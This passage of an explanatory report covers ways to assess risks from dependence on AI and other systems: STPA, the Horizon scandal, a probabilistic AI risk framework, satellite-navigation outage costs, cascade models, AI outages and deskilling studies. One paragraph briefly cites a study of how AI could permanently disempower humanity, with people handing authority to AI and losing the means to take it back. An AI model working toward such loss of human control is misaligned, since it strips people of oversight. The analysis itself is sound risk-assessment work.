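The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards like that one. Its users treat safety as a problem of control and ask how a person or machine could give the wrong instruction even though nothing has broken. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the standard guide to using the method on real projects, describes its four steps.

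The analysts first agree which losses to prevent. For the scan service, these might be deaths from missed or late diagnoses, and the loss of the region's ability to read scans without software. They then list the hazards. VTT, a Finnish research centre, defines a hazard in STPA as a state that comes before a loss and that designers can eliminate or control. Under this definition, it is a hazard for a patient with a tumour to have an all-clear report, but the tumour alone is not a hazard. The analysts also set the boundary of the system at this stage, as Electronic Design's *Why Current Safety Analysis Methods Fail at Covering Lethal System Designs* explains.

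Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who instructs whom, with instructions running down and feedback running up. In the scan service, a regulator licenses the software. Below the regulator, managers buy the software, switch it on or off, and hire radiologists. The radiologists and the software send reports to the doctors who treat patients. Everyone who gives instructions acts on beliefs about what is happening below them, which STPA users call a process model. For example, the managers might believe that the software misses 50 tumours in every 1,000.

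In the third step, the analysts look for circumstances in which each instruction would be unsafe, checking four possibilities. The table shows this analysis for one instruction, the managers' order to suspend the software and send its scans to the radiologists.

| How the instruction could be unsafe | Example in the scan service (invented) |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The software starts missing one kind of tumour and the managers leave it on |
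| Somebody gives it when it does harm | The managers suspend sound software after a false alarm, and 1,500 scans a day go unread |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The managers suspend the software six months after the fault began |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The managers switch the software back on before the supplier has found the fault |

The fourth step is to work out why each of these might happen. The managers may have good information and decide badly, perhaps because suspending the software would cost them a bonus. Their order may never reach the night shift. Or they may believe something false about the software, because the feedback they get is wrong, late or missing.

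Missing feedback is the most worrying case for the scan service. When the software reports a tumour, a surgeon takes a sample, and the service soon learns whether the report was right. When it reports a clear scan, the patient goes home. If the software missed a tumour, another doctor may find it a year later in another town, and nobody tells the scan service. Suppose 1,000 patients a year have a tumour, and an update doubles the number the software misses from 50 to 100. The managers see only that the number of tumours found has fallen from 950 to 900, or about 5 per cent, which is well within normal year-to-year variation.

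The regional cancer registry could send every new diagnosis to the service, where staff could look up the patient's earlier scans. This would work far better than asking radiologists to reread a random sample of clear scans, which would hardly help. The service reads about 730,000 scans a year, and before the update roughly one in 14,600 clear reports misses a tumour. A radiologist rereading 50 a day would need about 290 working days to find one. STPA is useful here because an analyst who draws the diagram can see that no arrow runs from the misdiagnosed patient to the managers, even without knowing anything about the fault in the update.

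Analysts can use the same procedure on slow changes if they treat hiring and training as instructions too. "The managers close a training post when too few readers remain for urgent scans" is an unsafe instruction, and one likely reason for it is that nobody tells the managers how many scans the remaining staff could read unaided. But analysts will find this unsafe instruction only if they put the loss of human ability on their list in the first step. If they list only harm to patients this year, they will probably conclude that closing the post is safe.

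There is some evidence that STPA finds hazards and causes that other methods miss. HyungJun Kim, in slides on subsea engineering, describes a trial in which Japan's space agency used STPA on an unmanned spacecraft. The analysis found everything that an earlier fault tree analysis had found, plus further hazards from design flaws, software errors and interactions between parts. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a published safety argument for an advanced AI system and concluded that it can identify causes that less structured methods may overlook. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts it into a guideline for AI that covers how developers build a system as well as how people use it. However, finding more hazards doesn't necessarily make an analysis better, and the fourth step still depends on the analysts' imagination. Thomas (2025),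 in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a fixed form for describing causes, partly because beginners get stuck at this step and partly so that reviewers can spot gaps.

### The Post Office Horizon scandal

The British Post Office's Horizon system is a hard test for any such method, because the harm came mostly from what people did with the computer's output. Self-employed subpostmasters run most Post Office branches under contract. In 1999 the Post Office began a national roll-out of Horizon, an accounting system built by a Fujitsu company. The software recorded every transaction and calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. When a branch had less, the Post Office generally expected the subpostmaster to make up the difference. In some cases no money was missing, and faults in the software had created the shortfall.

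The Post Office gradually came to treat the figures as reliable. The contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but in practice the Post Office held them liable for any shortfall they couldn't explain, and few could explain one with the limited data on their screens. Many who rang the helpline later testified that staff had told them nobody else was having the problem. At first, subpostmasters could sometimes hold a disputed sum in a separate account, but the Post Office removed that option in 2005. After that, they could use the screen to pay a shortfall but not to dispute it.

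The courts went through a similar change. A 1984 law required anyone who relied on computer evidence to show that the computer was working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing it. The commissioners thought the rule was hard to satisfy for complex systems and that most computer errors were either easy to notice or came from bad data entry. Parliament repealed it in 1999, with effect from 2000. Criminal courts then presumed that a computer had worked properly unless someone produced evidence that it had not. A subpostmaster on trial needed evidence of faults in Horizon, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of it. The Post Office also brought many of the prosecutions itself, although it was the supposed victim and had investigated the cases.

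In a civil case in 2007, the High Court ordered Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster who could not afford a lawyer, to pay about £26,000 for a shortfall and £321,000 in costs. Each such victory gave the Post Office another reason to think its records were sound. In December 2019 the High Court found that the original version of Horizon had not been remotely robust, that its faults could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts from a distance. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

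Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. He reported that about 1,000 people had been convicted and about 10,000 were eligible for compensation. At least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result. He also concluded that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original system could make such errors.

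Nobody could have carried out an STPA in 1999, since Leveson published the theory behind it only in 2004. If a team had had the method, it would have drawn the Post Office's investigators as controllers of the branches, with the power to demand money, suspend a subpostmaster or prosecute. Horizon's balance would have been their main feedback, and their process model would have been that a shortfall on the screen meant missing cash. The third step would then have led almost mechanically to the unsafe instruction, in which the Post Office prosecutes somebody when no money is missing.

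The team could have found several reasons for it without knowing of any specific bug. The balance could be wrong, and accounting discrepancies had turned up during the live trial that year. A subpostmaster had no reliable way to challenge the balance. Anyone drawing the diagram would also have asked who else could change a branch's accounts, and Fujitsu's support staff could. The change in the law of evidence was public too, but the team would have considered it only if their analysis included the courts.

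They could hardly have predicted that the prosecutions would go on for some sixteen years, or that the Post Office would defend the system so stubbornly. A better analysis probably would not have prevented the scandal either. Staff at the supplier had criticised the quality of the counter software in an internal report in 1998, so at least part of the problem was that people who had been warned did too little.

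This exercise is easier in hindsight than it would have been at the time. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events and told some of them how the events had turned out. Those who were told rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. Anyone applying STPA to Horizon today knows which arrow in the diagram to look for. A team in 1999 might have listed 300 unsafe instructions, with wrongful prosecution far down the list. A fairer test would give analysts who had never heard of Horizon its documents from 1999, along with those of several computer systems that caused no scandal, and count how many of their warnings came true for each system. Until someone does that, the Horizon case shows only that STPA could have identified the hazard.

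### The 2025 framework for AI

If a team ends up with 300 unsafe instructions, STPA has no step for deciding which to deal with first. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to rank hazards, based on methods from nuclear power and spaceflight. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately prefer breadth to depth because they think a mediocre answer to the right question is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

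An assessor starts with a taxonomy of the AI system's aspects, which fall into four categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is what it knows about risky subjects, such as biology. Affordances are what its surroundings allow it to do, for instance through access to tools or the internet. Impact domains are where harm would occur, whether to individuals, society or the natural world. The assessor takes one aspect at a time, supposes it is as strong as it plausibly could be while the rest stay the same, and asks what harm would become possible. The answer should include harm from incompetence and harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something people do not want. A deeper assessment also covers pairs of aspects.

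The assessor then traces a pathway from the aspect to the harm. For the scan service, a forward pathway might start with "cognitive offloading", one of the capabilities on the list. The software reads scans so well that managers stop hiring radiologists, the number of readers falls, an outage lasts a month, and patients die waiting. Working backwards, the assessor starts from deaths among patients with unread scans and asks what would have to be true for them to happen. The assessor could then find a closed training scheme that nobody had connected with the software. Wisakanto and colleagues also provide terms for how harm spreads. "Accumulation" means small harms add up to a large one, and "entrainment" means using a system creates pressure to keep using it.

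Each pathway gets a severity level, and assessors can use any of several measures to choose it. These are the thresholds for deaths, with some of the framework's reference examples:

| Level | Name | Deaths | Example of similar severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2 | Tragic | 20 or more | A plane crash |
| 3 | Severe | 700 or more | Hurricane Katrina |
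| 4 | Devastating | 40,000 or more | The Iraq War |
| 5 | Extreme | 3.5 million or more | The Second World War |
| 6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | A third world war |

The thresholds come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers and rounding: 21, then 21 × 34 = 714, then 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on. The bands get wider as the harm gets worse, which is meant to reflect how large harms cascade through society.

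There are also nine levels of likelihood, most of them spanning a factor of ten. The assessor breaks the pathway into steps and multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that supplier A's software has a 0.1 chance of failing for a month within five years, supplier B then has a 0.3 chance of being unable to take over, and the delay then has a 0.5 chance of killing at least 20 patients. The product is 0.015, which falls in the band from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. A lookup table combines that band with severity level 2 to give a risk level of 5 on a scale from 0 to 9.

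The results go into a report card, which shows the highest risk level for each group of aspects and for the whole system. It also charts six broad dangers, such as the breakdown of governance and the failure of critical infrastructure. A separate log records the reasoning behind every estimate. When team members disagree, they compare their assumptions and then record the highest estimate that still seems well justified, to avoid understating the risk.

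This scheme does cover slow dependence. Besides cognitive offloading and the two kinds of spread, its examples include "over-dependency on the system in a group of notable size", at severity level 2. Wisakanto and colleagues also describe how medical practice could adapt to a biased diagnostic system until whole groups of patients suffer. An assessor who followed the workbook would probably consider deskilling at least once.

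Harm from dependence is harder to measure than to find. The examples of an assessment period are one year and five years, though an assessor may choose a longer one. A hospital could lose most of the people who can read its scans over twenty years, with little change in the first five. The severity table has rows for deaths, money, unemployment and several other harms but none for lost skill, so the assessor would have to express the loss of a region's last radiologist in deaths or dollars. Taking the highest level across scenarios prevents a serious one from being averaged out, but fifty harms at level 2 are still rated 2 unless someone writes a scenario for their combined effect. Assessments also usually cover one AI system or product line, whereas a profession may lose its skills because of a dozen products from different companies. Wisakanto and colleagues call for better ways to model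 failures that several AI systems share.

The workbook was still an early version in user testing when they described it, and they had not yet published full case studies. In their own comparison of assessment methods, they rate probabilistic risk assessment high for considering how severe a harm is and low for enforcing objectivity. Those ratings seem fair, so the report card's single-digit scores deserve less confidence than the log behind them.

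### Writing scenarios

Sometimes there is no stable system to analyse. Over thirty years the scan service may merge with another, change suppliers and come under a different ministry, so a control diagram drawn today would eventually describe a system that no longer exists. In such cases, the best way to find hazards is often to write a scenario, an account of how events might unfold. In one scenario for the scan service, the last training post closes in year 3, the neighbouring hospitals have closed theirs by year 8, and the supplier triples its price in year 15 because it knows nobody can refuse. Nothing malfunctions in this scenario, so neither FMEA nor a checklist of technical faults would be likely to produce it.

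Adding detail to a scenario makes it more vivid but less likely, so a good story seems more probable than it is. If five things must happen in turn and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence has a chance of about 33 per cent. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) guard against this error by requiring a separate argument for each step in a pathway. In their account of permanent human disempowerment, people first transfer important authority to AI, then lose meaningful agency, and then lose any realistic means of getting it back. They point out that delegation alone does not establish that outcome, because people may keep the power to revise the arrangement. For the scan service, the equivalent questions are whether the hospitals could still reopen the training posts in year 8, and what would stop them.

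### What hazard lists leave out

All of these methods produce lists of hazards, which leave out any that nobody thought of. Assessors can sometimes estimate how many are missing. Suppose two teams work separately, one finds 40 hazards and the other 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, the total is 60. The teams have found 50 between them, so about 10 remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. But the estimate assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find and that the teams think independently. Two teams of hospital engineers will tend to overlook the same hazards, which makes the true number higher than the estimate, perhaps much higher. It helps if the second team includes someone with a different background, such as a nurse or an accountant.

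Lists also lead people to consider hazards one at a time. Sixty hazards make 1,770 pairs and 34,220 groups of three, which is too many to go through. Wisakanto and colleagues provide a grid for pairs of aspects, but for larger combinations they suggest collecting known and imagined threats rather than working through every possibility. A dependence map can narrow the search, because hazards that involve the same supplier or the same staff are the most likely to make each other worse. On the map of the scan service, for example, a faulty update would appear next to a shortage of the readers needed to take over from the software.

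The last weakness is where analysts draw the boundary of their study. A technical review of Horizon that examined only the computer system could have counted every bug without mentioning that subpostmasters were imprisoned. A sensible minimum is to include everyone who acts on the machine's output and everyone who would have to do its work if it stopped. For the scan service, this covers the treating doctors, the cancer registry, the agency that supplies temporary readers and the neighbouring hospitals that rely on the same agency. Analysts should record where they drew the boundary and why, so that whoever repeats the work in five years can check whether it was a mistake.

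## Estimating the cost of a sudden loss

After listing its hazards, a team has to work out how bad each one would be. The cost of a sudden loss is the easiest to estimate, because the loss has a clear start and the machine usually returns to service. Economists have studied the loss of satellite navigation more closely than any other case. Farmers, ports, ambulance crews and phone companies all use the same free signals, mostly from the American Global Positioning System (GPS), so one event could cut them all off.

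### What losing satellite navigation would cost

The most often quoted estimate of the cost of losing GPS is $1 billion a day for the United States. It comes from *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019), a study by the research institute RTI International for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The team set out to value the benefits of GPS to private industry since 1984, and added an estimate for an outage after federal agencies asked about it. The Department of Commerce chose the 30-day duration without knowing whether a solar storm or an attack could cause so long a loss. The team assumed that the Russian, European and Chinese satellites would fail too, since many receivers could otherwise switch to them. They interviewed nearly 200 specialists, surveyed smartphone users and land surveyors, and estimated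 the loss separately for ten industries.

The estimated total loss was $30.3 billion, with a range of $16 billion to $35 billion. Maritime industries would lose $10.4 billion, telecommunications $9.8 billion and operators of vehicle fleets $4.1 billion. If the GPS outage came in April or May, when American farmers plant with satellite-guided machines, agriculture would add $15.1 billion, for a total of $45.4 billion. O'Connor and colleagues call the result a rough order of magnitude and expect the true loss to be higher, partly because they chose most of the industries for how much they gained from the precision of GPS. O'Connor and Gallaher (2019) explain in their slides on the study that this choice left out rail and aviation.

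The study estimates a maritime loss even though it found that GPS had brought shipping almost no measurable benefit. It measured the benefit against a world that kept Loran, the radio navigation system mariners already had. The loss estimate instead assumes that GPS disappears tomorrow, when ships and ports would have little to go back to because the United States switched Loran off once GPS was available. About two-thirds of the maritime loss would arise in ports, some of which could come to a standstill in the first few days and then gradually recover, with a growing backlog of containers.

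The consultancy London Economics has made similar estimates for the United Kingdom. In 2017 it estimated that a five-day outage of global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) would cost £5.2 billion. According to GeoConnexion, £1.7 billion of this was lost output, and the other £3.5 billion was the loss of benefits that do not count as output. Flytkjær and Sabri (2023) updated the estimate in *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS*. They assumed a seven-day outage, which the government treats as a reasonable worst case, and arrived at £7.644 billion. They wrote the update in 2021 but used economic data from 2019, because the pandemic and Brexit had made later years abnormal.

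Emergency services, roads and maritime industries account for 88 per cent of that loss. Call handlers would take longer to find callers and direct ambulances, motorists would get lost and slow everyone else down, and automatic cranes in ports would stop. Stock exchanges would lose nothing in a week, since their own clocks keep good enough time.

Flytkjær and Sabri give the published total as £7,644 million in most places but £7,625 million in one. An error in the subtotal for the minor sectors accounts for the difference: it is stated as £583 million, but the rows add up to £564 million. This error of a quarter of 1 per cent hardly matters beside the other uncertainties, but it is a reason not to quote the total to four digits.

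The estimated cost has risen since 2017 mostly because the newer estimate assumes an outage two days longer. Wider use of satellite navigation added £1,174 million, but better backup clocks and other protection subtracted £1,171 million, so British users came to rely more on the signals without becoming much more exposed to losing them. The estimated loss from road navigation fell because more drivers now navigate by smartphone, which can also work out its position from Wi-Fi and phone masts.

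Relative to the benefits of satellite navigation, the estimated cost of an outage is much higher in the British study than in the American one. Flytkjær and Sabri value the benefits at £13.6 billion a year, or about £260 million a week, and a week's outage would cost about 29 times the weekly figure. In the American study, the benefits were about $302 billion in 2017, or $25 billion a month, and a month's outage would cost 1.2 times the monthly figure.

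Much of this contrast probably comes from the method. For vehicle fleets, O'Connor and colleagues took one month of benefits, $4.2 billion, and subtracted a little for the fuel that drivers would continue to save through better habits. This assumes that a company that lost GPS would be no worse off than if it had never had it. A delivery company that has thrown out its maps and let its dispatchers go would be worse off. O'Connor and colleagues acknowledge that they left out this kind of disruption, so their figure for fleets largely excludes the cost of dependence.

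The newest estimate is in a Norwegian study by Johnsen, Jørgensen and colleagues (2026), *Samfunnsøkonomisk analyse av satellittbaserte PNT-tjenester* ("Economic analysis of satellite-based positioning, navigation and timing services"). It puts the direct cost of losing these services for seven days at 3.4 billion kroner, excluding costs to the armed forces. More than half would fall on the oil industry.

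| | United States | United Kingdom | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | O’Connor and colleagues | Flytkjær and Sabri | Johnsen and colleagues |
| Length of outage | 30 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Total cost | $30.3 billion | £7.6 billion | 3.4 billion kroner |
| Average per day | $1.0 billion | £1.1 billion | 0.5 billion kroner |
| Largest item | Maritime, 34% | Emergency services, 46% | Oil, 53% |
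| Emergency services | No separate estimate | 46% | 3% |

The British economy is several times smaller than the American one, yet its estimated loss per day is larger. Emergency services make up nearly half the British total but 3 per cent of the Norwegian one. Differences in how well ambulance crews navigate are unlikely to explain so large a gap. It more likely reflects what each team counted and how it valued a delay, and an assessor who uses one of these totals also accepts those choices.

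RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for GPS backups, found the American figure "very difficult to swallow". The United States produces over $55 billion a day, so the estimate implies a loss of less than 2 per cent of daily output, whereas RNTF expected much of the economy to run at a small fraction of its normal level. RNTF offered no estimate of its own, and a high one would help its campaign. But its complaint that the estimate leaves out some losses is fair, and O'Connor and colleagues had made much the same point.

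Evidence from real disruptions is thin and comes from aviation, which prepares well for them. London Economics' *Flying blind* (2024) examined satellite-navigation disruptions at two major American airports and found that delays, diversions and cancellations stayed close to the annual average. Aircraft have several other ways to navigate, and Flytkjær and Sabri likewise estimate the loss to British aviation at only £4 million in a week. There is no similar evidence that ports can cope. No one has seen every satellite constellation fail at once, either. Europe's Galileo was down for about a week in July 2019, but nearly all receivers could also use GPS.

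Flytkjær and Sabri also estimated the cost of two local incidents. False signals near Heathrow and the M25 motorway would cost about £1.3 million. Jamming at the port of Dover for 24 hours could cost up to £334 million, the value of all the goods that pass through in a day. This upper limit is too high for most cargo, since goods such as washing machines keep their value when they arrive a day late, although fresh fish does not.

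Officials still use these numbers. The British government cited the £1.4 billion estimate for a 24-hour outage when it announced spending on backup systems, according to Inside GNSS's *UK Commits £155 Million to eLoran, Timing and GNSS Monitoring*. Flytkjær and Sabri had warned that their results might soon be out of date.

### How a loss spreads from one sector to another

Johnsen and colleagues caution that adding up the direct losses is not enough. Power, finance and telecommunications have small direct losses in their study, but every other sector depends on them. The American fleet estimate, for example, leaves out the mobile networks that drivers use to talk to their dispatchers, although the same study predicts that those networks would degrade badly.

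The inoperability input–output model is a standard way to include such links. Yacov Haimes and Pu Jiang introduced it in 2001, adapting Wassily Leontief's tables of what each industry buys from the others. Inoperability is the share of its normal output that a sector fails to deliver, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (complete failure). The model has one equation:

q = A\*q + c\*

Here c\* lists the losses the event causes directly, and q lists the final losses, after the sectors have affected one another. A\* is a grid of coefficients that measure how much each sector depends on each of the others. A coefficient of 0.5 means that a sector loses 0.5 per cent of its output for every 1 per cent that its supplier loses.

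Take two sectors, with invented numbers. A fault stops 20 per cent of cloud computing and does nothing directly to health care. Health care needs the cloud at 0.5, because hospitals keep their records there. The cloud needs health care at 0.3, because data-centre staff who are ill and untreated can't work (0.3 is surely too high, but it makes the loop easy to see). The equations are:

- cloud loss = 0.2 + 0.3 × health loss
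- health loss = 0.5 × cloud loss

The 20 per cent loss in the cloud causes a 10 per cent loss in health care. That causes a further 3 per cent loss in the cloud, which causes a further 1.5 per cent loss in health care, and so on in ever smaller rounds. Substituting the second equation into the first gives a total cloud loss of 0.2 + 0.15 × the total cloud loss, so it equals 0.2 ÷ 0.85, or about 23.5 per cent. The total health care loss is half of that, about 11.8 per cent.

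To turn these shares into money, an analyst multiplies each by the sector's output. If the cloud sector produces £100 million a day and health care £500 million (also invented), the losses are £23.5 million and £58.8 million. An estimate of direct losses alone would have put the total at £20 million and left out health care, which loses the most.

The model's simplicity is also its weakness. Its links are fixed, so the coefficient of 0.5 stays the same whether the outage lasts an hour or a month. It leaves out stocks, though a hospital with a week's supply of drugs would lose nothing in the first week if its supplier's computers failed. It also leaves out improvisation. If hospital staff switched to paper and lowered the coefficient from 0.5 to 0.2, health care would lose about 4.3 per cent instead of 11.8. A later, dynamic version of the model lets sectors recover over time, but it requires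 an estimate of how fast they recover.

Other errors make the losses look too small. Analysts usually derive the coefficients from records of what industries buy, which are a poor guide to what they need. Satellite time signals are free, so they would not appear in these records. Averages can also mislead, since a loss of 11.8 per cent might mean that every hospital works a little more slowly or that one hospital in nine closes.

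The equation also gives impossible results when sectors depend on each other very strongly. With both coefficients at 0.9, the same 20 per cent fault gives a cloud loss of 0.2 ÷ 0.19, or 105 per cent.

### Why coupled networks can collapse abruptly

In the input–output model, doubling the shock always doubles the damage. In a cascade, where one system's failure spreads to others that need it, the damage need not be proportional to the shock. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), by Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues, uses a model to show how this can happen. *Nature* published the work in 2010.

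The overview *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) uses the example of power stations and computer servers. Every station needs one server to control it, and every server needs one station for its electricity. A station must also be connected to the main body of the grid, and a server to the main body of the computer network. When a storm knocks out some stations, the servers they power shut down. This cuts other servers off from the computer network, so those servers fail too, and the stations they control shut down. The grid breaks up further, and the damage passes back and forth between the two networks until it stops spreading or little of either network is left.

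The mathematics is short if the links are random. Let *p* be the share of stations that survive the storm, *k* the average number of links per station or server, and *P* the share still working at the end. In a single network, a station needs at least one link to the part that still works, which gives

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

In a coupled pair, a station needs such a link in its own network and its server needs one in the other, so the bracket appears twice:

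P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

That square makes a large difference. Suppose each station and server has four links on average. A single network keeps a working core until *p* falls to 1/*k*, or 25 per cent, which means losing three-quarters of its stations. The core shrinks smoothly to nothing as the damage approaches that point. The coupled pair collapses when *p* falls to about 2.46/*k*, or 61 per cent, after a loss of only 39 per cent. At that point, the working share of each network drops abruptly from 31 per cent to almost nothing. A single network with the same damage would still have 54 per cent working.

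The collapse is abrupt because, near the threshold, each round of failures in one network does just enough damage to start another round in the other. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of this research, describes the same contrast between gradual failure in isolated networks and sudden collapse in coupled ones.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that coupling two networks can reverse a familiar rule of network design. A single network in which a few hubs have many links withstands random failures better than one with evenly spread links, but when two networks are coupled, the kind with hubs is more fragile. A hub can fail because the one server it needs in the other network is poorly connected and goes down.

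Real grids are not random, and their operators can disconnect customers, reroute power and repair lines, so the 39 per cent figure is not a forecast for any country. Many power stations can also run for a while without their usual computers. In 2010, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin showed that the collapse becomes gradual again if few enough parts of each network need a partner in the other. A hospital with its own generator is an example of a part that doesn't need one. The model is still a good reason to be cautious about relying on past experience, since a country could come through twenty small failures easily and learn little about what a slightly larger one would do.

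### The outages of 2025 and 2026

Most outages have been short and poorly recorded. For AI services, the figures people quote come from Ookla, the company that runs Downdetector, a website where users report problems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026), the company counted six major disruption days from January to March 2025 and 51 in the same months of 2026. A service has a major disruption day when American users file more than ten times its normal daily number of reports.

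These figures do not show that AI became eight times less reliable. Anthropic's Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days, Google's Gemini for seven, Microsoft Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. These counts add up to the total, so a day on which two services failed counts twice. The threshold is relative, so a service with few reports on an ordinary day can pass it more easily than one with many. Reports also depend on who notices a failure. A thousand students may complain within minutes, while a company whose software calls a model overnight may never visit Downdetector. User reports do not show how long a failure lasted or what work stopped.

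Overlapping failures matter more to anyone who counts on a second supplier. ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping disruptions that lasted about two to three hours in early September 2026. ITPro gives no cause. The three may have shared a supplier, customers leaving one service may have overloaded the others, or the timing may have been a coincidence. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. An analyst also told ITPro that, as far as he knew, customers who switch models cannot take a conversation in progress with them.

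In November 2026 several large failures came within about a week, as the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* describes:

- Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed around the world. The company blamed, in part, a failed server upgrade and a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install over the summer.
- A malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. United Airlines had a separate failure days later.
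- A software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed customers' payments.

The companies and the government said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures. Many people online blamed AI, but Microsoft said that AI and AI agents had not caused its outage, and a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Daily Sabah said that public information did not establish any direct involvement of AI.

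AI may be indirectly linked to one outage. AI tools had recently helped find serious weaknesses in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations were hurrying to fix them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that an outage at the National Security Agency that week happened because some systems did not restart properly after such a fix. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that AI could bring more outages in this way. The mechanism is plausible, but it has only one reported example, and nothing published ties it to the aviation or banking failures. Several of the November failures began with ordinary updates or maintenance, as did the outage caused by CrowdStrike's faulty file in 2024.

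Past outages help an assessor check a dependence map, because they show which services stop when a given system fails. They are less useful for estimating costs, because nobody observed what the same customers would have done that week without the outage.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban as a natural experiment

Economists try to estimate the cost of suddenly losing a tool by studying natural experiments, in which an outside event takes the tool away from one group but not from a similar one. One began at the end of March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in the country for about four weeks. Developers in neighbouring countries kept access, and GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, recorded both groups' activity.

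The usual method is called difference-in-differences. If Italian output fell by 20 per cent after the ban and output elsewhere fell by 5 per cent over the same days (invented figures), the estimated effect of the ban is a fall of 15 percentage points. The method assumes that output in both places would have changed by the same percentage without the ban.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compares how often developers published releases, meaning finished versions of their software. Italian releases fell by around half in the first two business days after ChatGPT was blocked, then returned to normal. Total recorded activity did not change systematically. The study also found increased use of tools for getting round internet blocks, so part of the recovery may have come from people who had regained access to ChatGPT.

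Two later studies split developers by experience, with conflicting results. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that novices' productivity fell by 15.2 per cent during the ban, while that of intermediate and advanced users did not change significantly. The novices did not fully recover in the four weeks after ChatGPT returned, which the paper describes as a lasting disruption. But it also reports that no group's productivity after the ban differed significantly from its level before, so the evidence for lasting harm is weak.

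*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) suggests the opposite. Less experienced developers briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did less on routine tasks. The paper counts anyone who joined GitHub in 2017 or later as less experienced, and it checks its method by pretending that a ban began in April 2022, when there was none. The studies differ in how they define experience and productivity and in how many days they cover, so one cannot simply average their results, and nobody yet knows which developers the ban hurt most.

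Cheng, Lin and Zhao studied ChatGPT outages in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* They found that share trading declined while ChatGPT was down, especially for companies with recent news. Outages are useful for estimating the cost of a sudden loss because users can't see them coming, but they are so brief that an investor can often just wait for the service to return.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that natural experiments happen in real workplaces, but that researchers seldom see how people carried out each task. GitHub records show that a developer released less software, but not whether she was stuck, installing a workaround or taking time off.

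The larger difficulty is that harm may not rise in proportion to the length of an outage. Suppose the scan software in the invented health service stops for three hours and there is no second supplier. About 250 scans have to wait until the evening. If it stops for thirty days, the backlog of routine scans grows by 1,500 a day and reaches 45,000. From about the eleventh day, some patients wait longer than managers consider safe. In contrast, 240 separate three-hour outages would also add up to thirty days but might harm nobody.

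Multiplying up the cost of a short outage can also overestimate the cost of a long one. Flytkjær and Sabri estimate that the first 24 hours without satellite navigation would cost £1,424 million, but that a seven-day outage would cost an average of £1,092 million a day. O'Connor and colleagues expect ports to recover somewhat during a month without GPS, but mobile networks to get steadily worse as their backup clocks drift. The second week could therefore be better or worse than the first, depending on whether people find workarounds faster than their stocks run out.

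ChatGPT had also been public for only four months when Italy's ban began, so nearly all of the country's developers had learned to program without it and could go back to working as they had the previous autumn. A similar ban in 2043 could affect many people who had never worked without such tools.

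## Measuring the loss of human skill

A ban in 2043 would do the most damage if programmers had by then lost the ability to work without AI, or had never acquired it. Since 2025, researchers have published several attempts to measure such losses in doctors, students and programmers, and studies of airline pilots go back further. The results conflict, partly because few of the studies could have detected a lasting loss.

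### What a sound measurement needs

Researchers have to test people without the machine, once before they start using it and again later, because results achieved with the machine can hide a loss of skill. In the invented health service, a radiologist might get steadily worse at spotting tumours herself but still find 95 of every 100 with the software this year and 96 next year, because the software finds the ones she misses.

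Researchers need a comparison group without the machine, as in the studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Otherwise they might mistake a harder second set of scans for a loss of skill.

Researchers who run a short study can miss a slow loss of skill, or mistake a temporary dip, while staff get used to a new routine, for a permanent one. They also need to test how quickly the skill returns, because staff can still fall back on a skill they regain quickly. If radiologists recover their old accuracy after three days of reading scans without the machine, the loss is a minor problem, but if they need two years, they will be of little use in an outage.

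Losing a skill also differs from never acquiring it. A radiologist who trained before the software came and one who trained with it might both find 84 of 100 tumours unaided (all figures here are invented), but only the first has an old skill to revive. A before-and-after test would not reveal that a trainee had failed to acquire a skill, since their score might rise from 60 to 84 when it would have reached 90 without the software. To detect this, researchers must compare trainees who learned with the software to those who learned without it. Even that comparison leaves out people who never get trained. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) argues that firms that hire fewer juniors because of AI shrink the apprenticeships through which skill passes on. The paper has no new data, but the loss it describes would not show up in any test of existing staff.

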